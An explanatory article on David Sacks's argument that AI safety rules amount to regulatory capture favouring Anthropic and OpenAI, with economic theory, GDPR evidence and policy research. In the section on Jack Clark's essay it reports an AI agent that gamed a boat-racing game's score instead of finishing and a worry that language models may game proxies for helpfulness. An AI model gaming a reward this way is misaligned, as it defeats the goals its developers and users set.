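# David Sacks's case against AI safety regulation and the replies to it

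## Who David Sacks is and what he argues

David Sacks is an American technology investor and an adviser to President Donald Trump. He argues that the safety rules Anthropic and others propose for artificial intelligence would shield the largest developers, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, from competition and hurt startups. He calls this regulatory capture, meaning that regulation comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. Safety advocates reply that he misdescribes the rules, which often exempt small developers, and ignores the danger they are meant to address. Anthropic, the company Sacks attacks most often, defends itself similarly, though some of the advocates also sharply criticize Anthropic.

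The dispute was still going on at the end of November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a federal safety law, and Sacks replied that the proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs threshold would impose costs on small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

### Career and offices

Sacks was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal and later chief executive of Zenefits, a human-resources software firm, as Nover notes in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*. Between those jobs he founded Yammer, a workplace messaging service that Microsoft bought in 2012. He then turned to investing through the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast on technology and politics, where he has made much of his case against AI regulation.

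Trump chose Sacks for the new post of "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, before taking office. Trump wrote in the announcement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024), that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in both fields. "Czar" is shorthand with no legal meaning; the formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Trump's executive orders show what the holder could do.

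Trump signed one of these orders, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), three days into his term. It gave the president's science adviser, the national security adviser and Sacks 180 days to develop an action plan for AI. They also had to review everything federal agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, which Trump had revoked, and identify any measures that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. They could only identify these measures, and the head of the agency concerned was responsible for suspending, revising or rescinding them.

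In December 2025 Trump signed another order, this one against state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). It required the Commerce Secretary and the chairmen of two regulatory commissions to consult Sacks as they looked for state laws to criticise or override. A new litigation task force at the Justice Department also had to consult him about which laws to challenge in court. Sacks and the science adviser had to draft a recommendation to Congress for a single federal framework, which was probably the post's most substantial power. Formally, the czar wrote plans, reviewed other officials' measures and gave advice, but could not issue or repeal rules or bring cases. How much his advice counted depended on his standing with Trump, which executive orders do not show.

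Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a temporary status for outside experts, and was stepping down, Reuters reported. He remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), alongside Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Trump's January 2025 order setting up the council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), in the Federal Register, had made the czar a co-chair. The council advises the president and has no power to make rules, and its members are unpaid. Its co-chairs can request scientific and technical information from agencies, which must supply it as far as the law permits. The council lapses on 23 January 2027 unless the president extends it.

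The council's first thirteen members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist among them. Trump's first-term council had eight among its fifteen members.

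Headlines have continued to call Sacks Trump's AI adviser since March, which is accurate but incomplete. He made his more recent statements, including many of his best-known ones, as chair of an advisory committee, so they are not automatically government policy.

### What the disputed words mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The phrase has no settled legal meaning, and each legislature that uses it decides which models it covers.

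Legislators often draw that line with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply to a model or its developer. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to disclose how they handle safety, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 sets it at 10²⁵. Sacks puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, which is about ten times California's threshold and a hundred times the draft bill's.

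Legislators are worried about what a model can do, and they use the amount of computation used to train it as a proxy. A model's abilities are hard to establish before someone has tested it, but a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. The drawback is that a threshold fixed in a statute doesn't change as the technology does, and much of the argument between Sacks and Anthropic is about this problem.

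The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Many people, including Sacks, call such models "open source". His favourite example is Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. He says two American startups, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, trained its published weights further on their own data. A company can do this on its own machines without sending anything to China.

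Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. It matters because several states have passed AI safety laws, while Amodei was still asking Congress to pass one in late 2026. A president cannot cancel a state's law by executive order, so Trump's order of December 2025 relied on lawsuits, conditions on federal money, and the recommendation to Congress that Sacks had to help write.

### The parties

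The incumbents are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Sacks calls the industry a duopoly of the two. Anthropic has asked for rules more actively than OpenAI. It said it backed SB 53 because, without a legal duty to disclose, companies under competitive pressure would be tempted to cut back their safety programmes. It has since argued, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency is no longer enough, and that Congress should preempt state law only by passing something at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

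On the other side, Sacks speaks for startups, their investors, and developers who publish or build on open weights. These camps overlap more than the rhetoric suggests. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Sacks named OpenAI and Meta as American examples of the open development he wants to see. OpenAI, one of the two alleged beneficiaries of regulation, therefore also publishes the kind of model that regulation allegedly threatens.

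The debate also involves AI safety groups, some of which, such as Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 in California. Several groups told Zeff, for *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025), that Sacks and OpenAI were trying to intimidate critics with allegations about the groups' motives. Safety advocates and Anthropic do not always agree. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously, attacked the company's draft federal bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). The other participants are state legislators, who have written most of the rules so far, and Congress, which could displace those rules.

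### The case as a chain of claims

Sacks has never set out his position in one document. It is scattered over posts, podcasts and television interviews, but put in order it comes to six claims:

1. Warnings that AI will bring catastrophe are exaggerated.
2. Those warnings create a demand for rules, and the leading companies exploit it.
3. The rules cost small firms the most.
4. Open-weight models suffer worst of all.
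5. While American developers wait for permission, the United States loses ground to China.
6. Existing law, above all product liability, is enough.

Sacks largely dismisses the danger from AI. "AI has become the new climate change," he told the television host Larry Kudlow, meaning a supposedly imminent disaster that justifies government intervention on very little evidence. Fox Business reported the interview in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. By September 2026 he was telling CBS News, for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic". His dismissal rests on a view of how the industry will develop, and in the August 2025 remarks he predicted that no single superintelligence would capture everything. He expected general models to supply a base, startups to build specialised products on top, and open models to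 hold monopoly in check.

That is a reasonable answer to the fear that one company or one machine ends up in control. It is a much weaker answer to the other fears on Amodei's list, such as biological attacks. If a model can help someone make a weapon, having many competing models of the same strength doesn't reduce the danger and may increase it.

The dispute became famous after Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Of Sacks's claims, this one about motive matters least to the rest of his case. A company acting purely out of self-interest could still ask for a good rule, and a sincere company could ask for a rule that ruins its competitors.

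The claim about cost carries more weight. Sacks argues that some compliance costs are about the same for firms of any size, so a rich company can absorb them and a small one may not be able to. Trump made a similar point in his December 2025 order, which says that "50 different regulatory regimes" make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Amodei disputes the premise. He says that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training spend, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Reading the bills can settle at least part of this disagreement.

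Sacks's concern for open-weight models is partly about cost and partly about power. He wrote in August 2026 that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies believe it "too powerful to centralize". His most quoted line on the subject, a July 2026 warning of "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, was about proposals to treat Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft, not about safety law. He thought the proposals would scare American developers away from building on those models, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

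Sacks told an audience in June 2025 that China was only three to six months behind the United States in AI, CNN reported, and he called it "a very close race". So small a gap strengthens his objection to an approval regime, in which a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. Sacks calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with waiting in line. He says models would queue for testing and China would not adopt the same constraints. A delay of months could use up the US lead. The objection applies much less to a law that only requires developers to publish their safety practices.

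Sacks proposes relying on product liability, the legal duty of a maker to pay for harm caused by a defective product, instead of new rules. He argued in September 2026 that liability and market pressure already discipline the leading companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This argument depends heavily on the claim that the warnings are exaggerated, because liability makes companies pay after the harm is done and works well when the harm is small enough for them to pay for.

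So someone can accept some of the six claims and reject others. For example, a person who thinks the danger is real can still agree with Sacks that a particular bill would crush startups. Someone who thinks the danger is overblown can also see no harm in a disclosure law that applies only to the biggest developers.

### What he concedes

Sacks accepts that AI has risks, and the one he raises most readily is political. On another podcast he described "Orwellian AI" that lies to its users and rewrites history to suit those in power, a danger he considers more realistic than killer robots, as The Western Journal reported in *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*. He has also acknowledged a danger of the kind that safety advocates have in mind. In the interview where he compared AI to climate change, he described Anthropic's model Mythos as "at the level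 of a cyber weapon" and said the government should act if the evidence showed a problem.

He has also become somewhat more open to rules. In September 2026 he accepted narrow standards for transparency and for audits by truly independent bodies, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg interview. A month later, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

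Amodei says he wants rules that bind frontier companies and spare small ones. If he and Sacks both mean what they say, they disagree less than they sound, and much of their disagreement is about whether the bills, as written, do what Amodei says they do.

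## How a safety rule can protect the firms it regulates

Economists have studied for more than fifty years how a law can shield large companies from competition, mostly in older industries such as airlines, trucking, oil and banking. Sacks draws on their work when he accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy". Their theories make his worry about small firms plausible but give less support to his claim about Anthropic's motives. Later versions also cover how companies can use their influence to get weak rules or none, which his charge leaves out.

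### Why an industry might want regulation

The classic account is *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971 by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A common view at the time was that governments regulate an industry to protect the public, even if they sometimes do it badly. People now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler more than with anyone else, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

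Stigler asked why an industry with political power usually seeks rules from the state rather than money. He answered that a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps them out. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, and he thought they preferred quotas to cash because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He thought voters would reject the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote, but they cannot hold a referendum on every rule, so they leave such decisions to representatives.

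He tested the theory on trucks. In the early 1930s railways were losing short-haul freight to them, and every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Road quality affected these limits, as it would if states only wanted to protect their roads, but so did private interests. States with many trucks on farms allowed heavier ones, as did states where trucks threatened the railways less because the average rail journey was long. Together these factors explained about half the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways more directly. They allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the train, but 14,000 pounds for one that served a single station.

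Stigler's famous sentence is too strong, however. A retrospective in ProMarket puts it first among the article's weaknesses because Stigler "overclaims" in it. The economist Sam Peltzman keeps the insight in a less absolute form, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He notes that rules that do more good than harm for health or safety can still favour large firms. American drug makers must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but also led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman's version is probably the most useful for the AI dispute, because it allows that a safety law could protect both the public and Anthropic.

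Stigler also expected small firms to get better terms from regulation than efficiency alone would justify, because they have more influence over a legislature than over a market. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. A law that is more lenient toward small companies is therefore compatible with his theory.

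### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Bruce Yandle, a regulatory economist, joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body in Washington, where he reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics but found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were occasionally afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

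*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave the laws a public justification, and officials were content because the laws were easy to administer.

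In Sacks's version of the AI debate, safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers. Anthropic is one of those companies but presents itself as a Baptist, and a company can be both. Under Yandle's theory, the Baptists can be sincere and correct, and bootleggers can profit from a good law as well as a bad one. The theory also applies to campaigns against regulation. Yandle observed that removing a rule relieves some people and burdens others, so an investor who would profit from having no AI rules can campaign alongside someone who sincerely believes in open technology.

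In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Bruce Yandle later called his idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory". It explains why odd coalitions form, but it gives no way to tell which partner got the law passed.

A less famous part of the 1983 article matters more for startups. Yandle thought regulators prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. He wrote that such rules also have "a false ring of fairness". If he is right, a law can hurt small firms without anyone intending it.

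### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman compared raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a smaller one. Predatory pricing is expensive because the large firm sells more and so loses more than its rival, and any reward comes later. Raising a rival's costs can pay immediately, even if the rival survives. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

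A year later Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the idea to regulation. Suppose a firm sells *a* units at price *p* and has total costs *A*, so that its profit is *pa* − *A*. In a competitive market, a slight increase in the strictness of regulation, *r*, changes that profit by

*a* × (d*p*/d*r*) − ∂*A*/∂*r*.

The first term is the extra revenue from a higher price, and the second is the firm's own extra cost. The firm gains if the price rises by more than its cost per unit does.

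Suppose an AI company with 10 million subscribers has to spend $5 million a year on compliance, or 50 cents per subscriber. If the rule drives out some competitors and the company can then charge each subscriber a dollar more a year, it earns an extra $10 million and comes out $5 million ahead. A rival with 10,000 subscribers would need an extra $500 a year from each to cover the same bill.

A fixed compliance cost, such as a yearly audit, does not automatically raise prices. In a competitive market the price depends on the cost of supplying the last few customers, which the audit does not change. But a newcomer considers its whole cost per customer before deciding to enter, as Salop and colleagues note. A fixed cost therefore helps incumbents mainly by keeping other companies out or pushing them out. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most of the early theory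 was about costs that grow with output. The theory therefore needs this adjustment before anyone applies it to audits and paperwork.

The gain also depends on what else customers can use. If customers can easily switch to a product the rule does not cover, the incumbent cannot raise its price much and has to absorb the cost of complying. In AI, that product could be a free open-weight model that people already run on their own machines.

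Salop and colleagues saw little decisive evidence that firms had obtained safety or environmental rules solely for monopoly profits, and they noted that one rule can benefit both consumers and some producers. Their theory is most useful for ruling this motive out. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in monopoly profits, companies did not seek it for those profits, though it might still be a bad rule.

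### The arithmetic of fixed costs

Sacks's argument about startups depends on a simpler calculation. If a company spends *F* a year complying with a law and has yearly revenue *R*, its burden is *F*/*R*, the share of its revenue that goes to compliance. The table shows this burden for a law that costs every company $5 million a year, first without and then with an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

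| Yearly revenue | *F*/*R* without an exemption | *F*/*R* with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the burden on the smallest company, as a share of revenue, is a thousand times the burden on the largest. A cost of ten percent of revenue can easily equal a small company's entire profit, while a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice the same dollar cost. Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, applies this reasoning to audits of AI companies in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026).

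The exemption reverses the result for the smallest company, which now pays nothing, but its advantage is tiny because the giant still pays just 0.01%. Several AI laws and bills contain exemptions of roughly this kind. The company that has just crossed the threshold now has the most reason to complain, because its burden is a hundred times the giant's. It may also be the competitor that the giant has most reason to fear. A company slightly below the threshold also has a reason to stay there, because one more dollar of revenue would cost it $5 million.

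Compliance costs are rarely all fixed. A developer with more models has more to test, and one with more users probably has more incidents to report. If costs that grow with the company take up a share *v* of revenue, the total burden is *F*/*R* + *v*, and only the fixed part, *F*/*R*, puts small companies at a disadvantage. Whether a particular law hurts startups therefore depends on how large *F* is and whom the law covers.

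### What happened to airlines and to websites

Critics of AI regulation cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes. Erickson writes that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (an airline for the main long-distance routes). Stigler had said much the same in 1971, when the board was 33 years old. He also wrote that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew enormously, even though more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

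The airline case is strong evidence about officials who can keep firms out of a market. An airline could not fly a trunk route without the board's certificate, and the board did not give one to a newcomer. A law that makes AI developers publish their safety practices gives nobody that power, so the case counts against an approval regime but has little bearing on a disclosure law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is a closer comparison for disclosure and audit duties. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies anywhere that process the personal data of EU residents. These companies don't need a licence, but they must spend money on compliance. The largest fines are 4% of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 million in revenue could therefore be fined 40% of it, so the threat of a fine, like the cost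 of compliance, is greatest for small firms relative to their revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied more than 27,000 leading websites and recorded the outside technology vendors they used for tasks such as selling advertising or measuring their audience. In the week after the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU residents. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and sites that faced greater penalties dropped more. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, according to the 2023 version of the study. Much of the increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook, whose relative shares grew.

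That looks like what Sacks predicts, but most of it was temporary. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most. The cause is also uncertain. Large vendors have more resources for compliance, which is the *F*/*R* explanation, but Johnson and colleagues also suggest that websites may prefer them because their products are better. If so, a law that made websites use fewer vendors would have favoured the large ones even if compliance had cost nothing.

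The effect on smartphone apps seemed much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. In their model, a developer releases an app if it expects the revenue to exceed the fixed cost of development. The GDPR raised that cost and, by restricting targeted advertising, reduced revenue, so fewer apps were worth making. Because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, good ones vanish along with bad ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about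 a third of the benefit they got from apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had mostly measured a clean-up by Google. The company had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps on a larger scale than ever before. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, had no comparable drop. The Oxford researchers accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but they think the published figures are too high.

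They are probably right about the exit figure, since Apple's store is the obvious comparison and the study did not use it. But Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and Google's clean-up cannot explain the results. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These are developers' own accounts, and companies that had already closed could not answer.

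Investors may have reacted to the GDPR too. Jia and co-authors (2021), cited by Janßen and colleagues, found that European technology firms raised less venture capital after the regulation, relative to American firms.

The GDPR evidence supports a moderate version of Sacks's claim. Broad privacy rules pushed some small firms out of the market and helped large ones for a while, though the size of the effect is disputed. This evidence applies less well to AI if a safety law covers only a handful of developers, and such a law would not usually cut their advertising revenue.

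### What an accusation of capture has to prove

People who complain of regulatory capture in AI may mean that a rule favours incumbents, that a company is asking for a rule because it would benefit from it, or that officials serve the companies they supervise. Each claim can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Showing that a rule favours incumbents requires its text and an estimate of what it costs companies of different sizes. Figures on market entry and market share before and after the rule took effect are better still, if there is a comparison group. Motives are irrelevant. Drug-approval rules, for example, would favour large companies even if none had ever lobbied for them.

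Sacks's best-known accusation against Anthropic concerns the company's motives, which are harder to establish. Its public support for regulation proves little, since a sincere company and a cynical one would both express it. Internal documents would be better evidence, as would the company's conduct when safety and self-interest favor different choices. For example, a company that cared only about safety would have no reason to resist an amendment that spared small competitors and kept the safety duties for everyone who posed a serious risk, but a company that wanted protection from competitors would. The condition that Salop and colleagues derived is also useful here, because a company has little to gain competitively from a rule that costs its rivals nothing.

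Showing that officials serve companies requires a record of what the officials did, such as the licences they refused, the violations they ignored, and perhaps the jobs they took afterwards. Even then, a decision that pleases a company may be the right one. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so an accuser has to show both the harm and its cause. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who similarly argues that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture.

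By late November 2026, Congress had not passed the safety law that Amodei wanted, so no federal regulator had made decisions under it that anyone could examine. The claim that AI firms would capture federal safety officials was therefore still a prediction.

The worry that AI companies could capture their regulators is reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, an information gap between companies and regulators, and concentrated resources. AI has all three. Some supporters of regulation share the worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

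### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked how the industry influences American policy. The most common answer, in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, meaning that companies shape what policymakers think the problem is. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the management of information, such as withholding facts about a model, in 9. The intellectual and social status of industry figures and influence over the media each came up in 7. Lobbying expenditure is only one part of this influence, and some of these channels leave few public records.

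The experts mostly feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One, a think-tank executive, said that developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products, a reason that is now out of date. The other, an economist, thought the worry was irrelevant to an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars. The *F*/*R* example supports this, since $5 million is 0.5% of a billion dollars, and anyone who can pay for the training run can pay for compliance. But the argument does not apply to a startup with a much smaller model, which a badly drafted law might also cover.

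A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new compliance spending while their competitors have to catch up. This is closer to what Sacks suspects, and Salop and Scheffman's mandatory standard works in the same way.

Most of the interviewees, who followed the subject closely, did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy. Only a minority were concerned about the commonly described form of capture, in which incumbents demand strict rules to keep others out. The seventeen interviews date from early 2024, so they cannot establish whether the industry has captured policy now, and none of the interviewees spoke for the developers.

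Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially when they serve the interests of the companies making them. They cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. Their interviewees listed several arguments that companies use to set the agenda against regulation, including the need to beat China and the economic value of open-source models. Sacks makes versions of both arguments, which could still be correct even if they suit companies' interests.

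Birhane, Angius and colleagues are also concerned about weak rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), they listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification from companies or officials was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15.

These numbers are a weak measure of how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure that. They chose 25 of the articles from a collection that already concerned regulation and capture. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they identified no mechanism in common before discussing their differences. The study also treats "regulation stifles innovation" as a way to rationalise capture, so its results cannot show whether a given regulation does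 stifle innovation, which is what Sacks and his critics disagree about.

Tran and colleagues examined a narrower channel of influence with more data. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI and counted the evidence each cited. The comments gave little support to one theory of capture, which holds that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. This does not show that businesses had less influence. Earlier research on federal rulemaking, which Tran and colleagues review, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Companies can also make their case in private meetings.

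Tran and colleagues also describe an argument by Yew and Judge (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. This complicates the dispute about Anthropic, because a company that talks constantly about danger might face lighter regulation than it otherwise would. Capture through safety talk therefore need not produce the heavy rules that Sacks expects.

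Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a centralised government regulator, points out that AI threatens the economic interests of schools and universities, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies. These groups have political power, and if they gained control of an AI regulator, they could use it to hold back the technology that competes with them. That would hurt AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

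## The charge that AI companies spread fear to win regulation

Sacks has considerably changed his explanation of why Anthropic frightens people. In May 2025 he described the motive as mostly ideological. By October he was describing a plan to win favourable regulation, and in April 2026 he said that Anthropic uses fear to market its products. One company could have all these motives, but they need different evidence. They also fit together awkwardly, because a company that needs to buy as much computing power as it can has little reason to support a movement that wants governments to control it worldwide.

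### From "sensationalist" warnings to regulatory capture

Vice President JD Vance voiced this suspicion before Sacks did. In Paris in February 2025, he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Sacks made the charge more fully on 31 May 2025, in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. He granted that AI raises "legitimate concerns", including job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control, but complained that Anthropic kept choosing "the most sensationalist version" of each concern to get headlines.

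One of his two main examples was a forecast that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within two years, which he thought nobody could know. Amodei had actually told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs within one to five years. This claim is more modest, but Sacks's objection to false precision still has some force against it.

Sacks's other example was biological weapons. He said that about three years earlier Anthropic had publicised a sample of Claude's output that a bioterrorist could supposedly use. According to Sacks, the sample alarmed Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and so led to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. He said it was later "discredited", but named no source. His dates are imprecise at best, since Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. He also didn't mention that nine days before the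 episode, Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

Sacks then said that people were exaggerating to serve an agenda of "global AI governance". He traced it to effective altruism, a movement whose members look for ways to do the most good and often give money to reduce the risk from AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had funded a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped set it up, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another co-founder of Anthropic. Former Biden officials had also joined the company.

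The marriage and the hires are real, and they are a fair reason to ask how independent some of Anthropic's supporters are. But they are poor evidence that anyone is faking a fear of AI, because people who spent years giving away money over that fear were probably sincere.

The best-known commercial accusation in that episode came from Sacks's co-host Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with "key fundraising moments". Sacks made his own commercial charge on 14 October, when he followed the sentence about regulatory capture by calling Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported. He was responding to a post in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay about his fear of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It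 a White House Target*).

In November Sacks returned to the ideological version of the charge. Roytburg (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors. He made the marketing charge in April 2026, and by August he was talking about regulatory capture again, according to Fortune (2026).

### The essay that set off the October dispute

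*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), first given as a speech at a conference in Berkeley, compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark wrote that anyone who turns on the light now finds real creatures, and that some people are spending a great deal of money to convince the public otherwise.

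Clark gave several reasons for being "deeply afraid". The oldest dates from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI and published an account of an AI agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark thinks a language model that learns to maximise some proxy for helpfulness has the same problem. He was also worried that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of recognising its own situation, and that AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors.

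The essay is also optimistic. Clark expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought, and he believed researchers could make it safe, though he was not certain they could. His policy proposals were milder than his metaphors. He wanted companies to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the public. He also wanted the public to force companies like his to release economic data for people worried about jobs, monitoring data for those worried about children's mental health, and details of misaligned systems for those worried about misalignment. He did not ask for licences or limits on training.

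Sacks could still find support for his suspicion in what Clark wrote. Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that there would surely be a crisis, so companies should have policy ideas ready. Clark, whose job is to influence law, was describing how fear turns into law. Some of his language is also stronger than his evidence. He wrote that he was sure the pile of clothes was "coming to life", but his evidence was a model that sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. He did say that his policy views did not depend on whether AI is really self-aware.

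"Fear-mongering" is a defensible description of parts of the essay, but "regulatory capture" is much harder to defend, because a rule requiring companies to publish data about their own products would apply first to Anthropic and its largest rivals.

### What the blackmail study found

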